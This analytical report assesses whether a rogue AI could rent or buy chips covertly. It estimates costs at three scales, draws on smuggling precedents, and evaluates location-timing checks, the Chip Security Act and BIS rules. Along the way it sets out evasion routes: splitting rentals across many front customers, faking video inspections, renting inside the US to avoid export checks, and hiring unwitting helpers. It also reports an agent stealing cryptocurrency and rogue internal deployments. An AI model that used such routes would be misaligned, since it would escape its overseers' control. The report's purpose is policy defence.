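Nobody knows how loyal an AI's helpers would be. Cheng and Jamili had done business together since 2005, and both expected to profit from more orders. People hired online would have no such history with their employer. Some would presumably go to the police if they learned they were working for a rogue AI, but most might never find out.

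### What the computing would cost

AI chip rents vary a good deal between providers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November and the newer B200 at $9.52. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the H100 is cheaper for the same computing power, at $2.95 against about $3.80. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised H100 price of $3.53 in mid-October, against $2.74 in actual transactions. A new customer with no record would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

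Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a purchase price of $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card without a server. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* (2026) gives at least $400,000 for a complete system with eight chips, or $50,000 per chip. Renting a chip at $2.95 an hour adds up to $50,000 after a little under two years. Both companies sell computing, so their figures are best treated as rough.

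The lowest-power H100 card draws 350 watts, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe rental price per hour* (2026). The table uses a range of 350 to 1,400 watts per chip. The upper figure is a working assumption for the faster version, which draws more, plus the rest of the server and the cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Rent for a year | Price to buy | Power | Nearest past case | What would probably expose the buyer |
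|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.6 million | $2.5–5 million | 35–140 kilowatts | Janford Realtor, about 126 | The source of its money, or a cover story that didn't fit |
| 5,000 | $129 million | $125–250 million | 2–7 megawatts | Li Ming, about 5,600 | A seller's or provider's check on the customer |
| 100,000 | $2.6 billion | $2.5–5 billion | 35–140 megawatts | Megaspeed, about 111,000 | Its size |

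The case sizes are Epoch AI's, and all three rest on allegations.

### A hundred chips

A hundred H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 8 terabytes, enough to run a very large model or many copies of a smaller one. An AI with this much computing power could keep itself running and do some work, but it could not train a rival to the leading models.

Renting a hundred chips would cost about $7,000 a day. The North Korean workers whose laptops Chapman hosted earned $17.1 million, enough to pay that rent for more than six years. At about $55,000 per job, one year's rent would take around 47 remote jobs. A capable AI might manage that much work, although the North Koreans needed Chapman and other helpers to get hired and paid.

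Janford was a property company on paper, yet it allegedly got 400 A100 chips to China. A buyer with a better cover story would have attracted less attention, since thirteen servers is an ordinary order for a university or a young software company.

The AI's chips are therefore unlikely to give it away at this size, but its income is more likely to. If the money came from fraud, the victims would complain, and police could follow the payments to the computing provider. A month's rent is about $215,000, so a search with the $500,000 minimum that FinCEN used in its study of Iranian payments would miss it, but an investigation that began with a victim would still find it.

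### Five thousand chips

Renting 5,000 chips costs about $354,000 a day. A year's rent is more than a fifth of the UN's highest estimate of what all of North Korea's IT workers bring in in a year. An AI could hardly pay that from odd jobs, so it would need a profitable business, a large theft or a rich backer.

The record contains both a success and a failure at about this size. Epoch AI lists about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million, under the name Li Ming. English's failed order for 750 servers would have included 6,000 chips, at eight per server. Hao Global, a smaller case, got 1,776 chips to China.

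The market would also be an obstacle. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in the spring that providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of chip. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Elon Musk said in December that clusters of at least 1,024 chips with fast links were still scarce even at a premium, while prices for smaller clusters without such links were falling. A provider with a queue of customers can turn down one it doesn't know. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts cost only $2.35 an hour in March, but a provider that reserves thousands of chips for a year will want evidence that the customer can pay.

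The AI could instead rent 5,000 chips through fifty separate customers, each renting 100. That would suit an AI that wanted to run many copies of itself, but not one that wanted to train a better model. It would also create fifty sets of customer records. If two customers shared a phone number or a source of funds, an investigator who found one could find the other, as the UN Panel did with the five companies behind the cargo for Syria. The AI could probably avoid such careless links more reliably than human smugglers have, but hiding where $129 million came from would be harder.

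### A hundred thousand chips

Only the cases attributed to Megaspeed and to Supermicro's employees are comparable at this size, and neither buyer was a shell company. Megaspeed had staff, data-centre leases and contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary. In the Supermicro case, the buyer, Company-1, allegedly had help from a co-founder of its supplier.

Growth alone made both conspicuous. A rogue AI's company would need billions of dollars and about as much electricity as Megaspeed's 96-megawatt site in Malaysia. Landlords, power companies, banks and Nvidia would all know the company's name.

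A rogue AI would also depend on suppliers that can shut out a whole region at once. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in late November to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Smuggled hardware can also leave a trail after it arrives. According to EconoTimes, documents filed in China show that a rack of GB300 chips tied to a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed is collateral for a $14 million loan.

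Still, officials looked into Megaspeed for about two years before putting it on the Entity List. If a rogue AI hid behind a real cloud company of this size, officials might spend a long time wondering whether the company was working for China before considering any other hidden customer.

Even then the AI would have far less computing power than the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would have been less than half of one percent, and about 15% of what xAI had.

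### Could governments cut off the computing?

In a debate among AI safety researchers on the forum LessWrong, Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to earn more than its hardware cost could pay for copies of itself, adapt to avoid being shut down and become almost impossible to remove. In his example, a chip rents for a dollar an hour. If each copy reliably earns more than that, the number of copies can grow exponentially, although he expected it to level off eventually.

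Sceptics answered that such an AI would live on the fringes of society, where it would have to keep evading detection while trying to improve as fast as AI companies with far more computing power. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to detect. On this view, governments may struggle to stop an AI from stealing money but can fairly easily stop it from spending that money on chips.

Others thought this too optimistic. They pointed out that data-centre chips and gaming cards are scattered around the world with nobody tracking them, and that some providers ask new customers for very little information. One participant had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. An AI that ran as many separate groups, each with its own accounts and methods, might survive losing some of them. But the same people did not expect it to get very big. One of them declined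 to claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, that share would have been about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips ever smuggled to China.

Both sides think governments could keep a rogue AI small, but they disagree over whether anyone could get rid of it. The procurement record supports the sceptics on large purchases, since sellers looked hard at orders above $100 million and the biggest buyers attracted investigators. It supports them much less on small ones. Thousands of payments a year for Iran moved through American correspondent accounts, and FinCEN analysed them only afterwards.

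The sceptics also argue from competition, a point on which the record of smuggling offers no evidence. Anyone can rent the same chips and sell the same work legally. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a firm that tracks computing prices, estimates that running freely available models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (roughly, word fragments) if the chips are always busy. Ordinary businesses will push prices down towards that cost, which leaves little profit for a rogue AI that does the same work and also has to hide. To make more, it would need to be better than the free models or earn its money illegally.

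How much this matters depends on what a small rogue AI could do. If AI companies keep growing, an AI with a hundred chips would fall further behind them every month. If governments agreed to slow AI development, the rogue AI would be one of the few developers ignoring the agreement, and its hundred chips would matter more.

### What to expect

These predictions assume an AI that is about as capable as a competent group of human smugglers, has some money and has no support from a state.

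| Prediction | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It could rent about a hundred H100-equivalents | High | The order is ordinary, and no export takes place |
| It could keep that many running for several months, if necessary by moving between providers | Moderate | Known chip cases took over a year to produce charges, but a provider can close an account at once |
| An attempt to get several thousand chips in one place would lead a seller, provider or bank to examine the customer | High | Nvidia inspected a $120 million order and tried to verify English's |
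| That examination would stop the purchase | Moderate | It stopped English, but apparently not William or, for a long time, Company-1 |
| It could not secretly build up a hundred thousand chips | High | This takes billions of dollars, and both comparable buyers drew attention |
| Governments would find and switch off every small rental | Low | Small rentals leave few signs, and stored copies could start again elsewhere |

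The predictions are least certain for small rentals and for acquiring a hundred thousand chips, because there is little evidence about either. Nobody has a list of customers who rented a hundred chips under false names and were never found, so the predictions about small rentals are based on reasoning about which checks exist. The predictions about a hundred thousand chips are based on two cases, neither of which a court has decided.

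Most of the table would no longer apply if a state sponsored the AI. If a government gave it a protected building, money and staff, the AI would be in the same position as the missile workshop in Iran, and the record of the states would apply to it directly. Police could no longer seize the servers, and the AI could realistically acquire even several thousand chips. The sponsor would probably want to control the AI in return, and if it succeeded, the AI would no longer be rogue. A government could also shelter a rogue AI unknowingly, by protecting a company without checking who its real customer was.

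An AI that broke into someone else's data centre would not have to deal with a seller, bank or landlord, so we could learn very little about it from the evidence on front companies. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that during a test, an OpenAI agent took someone else's cryptocurrency to finish its task. An AI might also stay on its developer's machines. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

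The comparison would also fail for an AI much more capable than any smuggler. Investigators have relied heavily on human mistakes, such as giving a restaurant as a company's address or naming a group chat "GPU Partnership". A more capable AI might make few of them, and might talk its way past a compliance officer who would have stopped English. It could also earn money faster and persuade more people to help. It would still need electricity, and a hundred thousand chips would still need a very large building, so the prediction about the largest purchase should hold longest. But an AI that could set up a successful cloud company, with real customers and profits, would not need to hide the building, only who was making the decisions.

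## Which checks on chip sales and rentals would catch such a buyer?

Most proposed checks on AI chips track the chips' location, because their designers wanted to stop smugglers. A check can therefore work well against a state's front company but not apply to a buyer who never exports anything.

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They rate a check "high" if even a well-funded buyer linked to a state would struggle to evade it. A sophisticated buyer could evade a "medium" check, and a "low" one would fail against a buyer with moderate resources. They based the ratings on judgment rather than tests. The table combines their two video checks and sets each rating beside what the past cases suggest about the two kinds of buyer.

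| Check | Rating | A state's front company | A buyer in Texas who keeps the chips there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Can forge papers or buy through resellers | Has no export papers |
| Visiting the site | High | Has to produce the real machines | Can show the real machines |
| Video inspection | Medium | Might stage or fake the video | Can show the real machines |
| Recalling random chips | High | Cannot get a smuggled chip back in time | Can send any chip |
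| Timing a chip's reply | High | Cannot make a distant chip answer quickly | Answers from the right place |
| Closer checks on customers | Medium | May reveal links to a listed company | Could face them if US sellers made them |
| Auditing those checks | Medium | Loses the help of careless sellers | Same, if the audits covered US sales |
| Comparing the order with the customer's business | Low | Needs a better cover story | Needs a better cover story |
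| Auditing how much computing a cloud firm supplies | Medium | Has to split up large rentals | Could face it if it rents |

### Finding out whether the chips are still there

An auditor can pick some chips at random and trace each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. This could catch an American company that sells directly to a forbidden customer. It works poorly once foreign resellers are involved, because their records are hard to get.

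Inspectors who visit are harder to fool, though the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that smugglers will try. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to switch machines on, look for tampered labels and check the staff's credentials against a list sent in advance. But visits are expensive and BIS has few people to make them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet.

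Video inspections cost less. An auditor can rule out an old recording by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Someone could still replace the live video with an AI-generated one. A rogue AI would probably be better at this than human smugglers, so a "medium" rating may overstate how well video inspections would work against it.

In a recall check, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 chips and sent 200 of them to China, a recall of 20 chips would have about a 12% chance of including none of the 200 (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). Smugglers might put a missing chip's serial number on another chip, so the office receiving the chips would need staff who could spot a swap.

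Owners would lose little working time. At one American computing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, staff already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip.

BIS would need a register of serial numbers and owners to pick chips at random. A register would also have helped with Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia reportedly undercounted by 50,000. Ideally the register would include resales between foreign companies, but some governments might not cooperate.

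A rogue AI with servers in a Houston warehouse could pass all these checks, if they applied to it at all. A register that also covered domestic sales would still be useful. It would list the AI's front company as an owner without revealing who controlled it, but once investigators suspected the company, they could see how many chips it had bought and where it claimed to keep them.

### Timing a chip's reply

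A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique secret key, which they can use to prove their identity. The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature, so it knows which chip answered.
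4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took and works out the greatest possible distance.

The last step relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The signal travels there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometres of distance.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from the landmark in Singapore. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 3.1 milliseconds. The local networks at each end add about 5 milliseconds, according to *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on checking where websites are hosted. The reply therefore arrives after about 8 milliseconds. Even at the full speed of light, a signal can travel no more than 150 kilometres each way per millisecond of round trip, so the chip can be no more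 than 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip is not there.

The circle also includes Ho Chi Minh City, about 1,100 kilometres from Singapore. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would get its reply after about 5 milliseconds. That gives a circle with a radius of 750 kilometres, which rules out Ho Chi Minh City, about 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays always make the circles too big. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how to combine the reply times from several landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies the same method to rented chips, so that a customer can check where a cloud firm's machines are without relying on the firm's claims.

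Smugglers can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a congested line in Kuala Lumpur. The check therefore works only if the owner has to produce a fast reply and repeated slow ones lead to an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe other tricks. A private cable can carry a signal faster than the ordinary internet, which could make a chip seem closer than it is to a landmark that assumes ordinary speeds. Someone who took over a landmark could change its timings. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a machine in Kuala Lumpur with a stolen key could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

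The check works only when a chip is running and connected to the internet, so it can't track a chip in a shipping crate. Servers that smugglers divert on the way to their first data centre would never respond to it. The check also can't identify who is using a chip. A chip in Kuala Lumpur sends the same reply whether its user is a local hospital, an engineer in Hangzhou or a rogue AI.

### The Chip Security Act

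Nvidia has already started to use this method. On 30 November 2026, it announced tighter controls on how companies sell and use its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require newer cloud firms outside the United States, known as neoclouds, to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delay with data from the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired more chips than that.

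*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a Washington research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

Congress may soon require some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. Attestations would be the weakest option, since Tommy Shad English and his partners also signed one.

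The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later is better evidence that the method is feasible. Honest use of such a tool by most cloud firms will not show whether the method can withstand a determined smuggler.

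Cost is a weaker objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, $12.5 million would buy about 44 AI servers. Location checks also raise fewer privacy problems than visits or video feeds, which show much more of a company's business. They reveal roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it is computing.

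Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. Rehman objects that the March text allows "periodic" inspections, so a company could prepare by moving whatever it wanted to hide. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is too long, but notes that the department could move faster.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the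 Act will probably become law, though its final wording may differ.

The Act covers chips that go abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A chip shipped from an American factory to an American warehouse would need no tag, so the Act would not affect a rogue AI in Texas.

### The BIS rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a 2009 opinion and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS narrowed this exemption with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

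Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Several of the smuggling cases involved one of the four Asian countries. Officials can examine the customer when they review a licence application, but Qiang Hu's colleagues obtained genuine licences for pressure transducers by naming a false end user. Smugglers can also use countries outside these five, such as India, through which C4ADS traced diverted chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

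The rule also covers data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Anyone who sends advanced chips to such a data centre, knowing how it will use them, needs a licence, as does a data centre that later begins to serve such customers on that scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's units by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $20 million a year to rent at $2.95 an hour each.

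A data centre can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several connected sites, because BIS counts sites that share work as one system. But a Chinese customer might rent 500 chips from each of several unrelated firms, and no single rental would reach the limit. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so a hidden customer has an obvious false purpose to declare.

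The rule should make large rentals harder for states' front companies. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. It is too early to see results, because data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule would do very little against a rogue AI. BIS made the licence depend on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and an AI has none. Its company might have an address in Portugal and a Portuguese director, and a data centre in Malaysia would find nobody from an embargoed country behind it. Even if the data centre discovered that nobody seemed to be in charge, that alone would not trigger the licence requirement. The AI might also buy chips for Malaysia through an American company, because BIS exempts companies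 with US headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

Renting in the United States would be simpler still. The new BIS licence requirement covers chips sent abroad, so an American data centre does not need a licence to rent American chips to a customer in Ohio.

### What cloud firms could ask their customers

A rogue AI could avoid exporting anything, but it would still have to buy or rent chips from someone. Sellers already collect a customer's name, address, registration and sometimes financial statements. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald would have sellers also collect the names of owners and senior managers, the planned use and the site where the chips will run. Software would then search company records for links to sanctioned firms. This search might find a director shared by two companies, as in Baoxia Liu's network. It would probably find nothing wrong with a company like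 Osprey, which has a real history and no listed shareholder.

The AI's company would pass such a search because no government would have put it on a list. It would do worse if a person had to answer questions. English could not produce anyone from his Thai customer when the chip designer tried to verify that customer. An AI could produce a voice or a face on a call, but it would have to recruit someone if a provider insisted on meeting the director in person.

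Cloud firms could also compare what customers say they do with how much computing they rent. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating because a buyer can set up a company for which heavy use is normal. An AI could say, perhaps truthfully, that it runs a software business.

They think more of audits of what cloud firms actually supply. For each customer, the firm would calculate:

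total operations = top speed of one chip × share of the time it is busy × seconds rented × number of chips

A customer with 100 H100s that were busy 60% of the time would use about 1.5 × 10²³ operations in 30 days (989 trillion × 0.6 × 2.6 million × 100). A customer with 5,000 would use 50 times as much. The cloud firm would report such totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year. Customers can split their work between providers, so the paper also suggests that cloud firms share information, as American banks may do when they suspect money laundering. If fifty companies each rented 100 chips and paid from related accounts, the providers could see the pattern only by comparing records.

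Nvidia may be creating part of such a system for its own reasons. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. Customer names that the neoclouds had not verified would not help much, but Nvidia could at least notice the same customer at several providers.

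Privacy is a more serious objection to these audits than to location checks. Billing records and usage logs can reveal a company's plans, and many customers would dislike a government agency or a chip maker holding them. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audits to customers above some threshold in countries where misuse is likely. That would exempt most honest customers, but also a rogue AI with a hundred chips in Ohio. They note that some weapons research, too, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

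A lower threshold would catch more small renters, but it would also cover universities, start-ups and other ordinary customers. For rentals of this size, it may be more practical to verify a living person's identity and ask where the money comes from, without monitoring the computing. The AI could hire someone to pass that check, but the provider would then have a name and a payment record to give the police.
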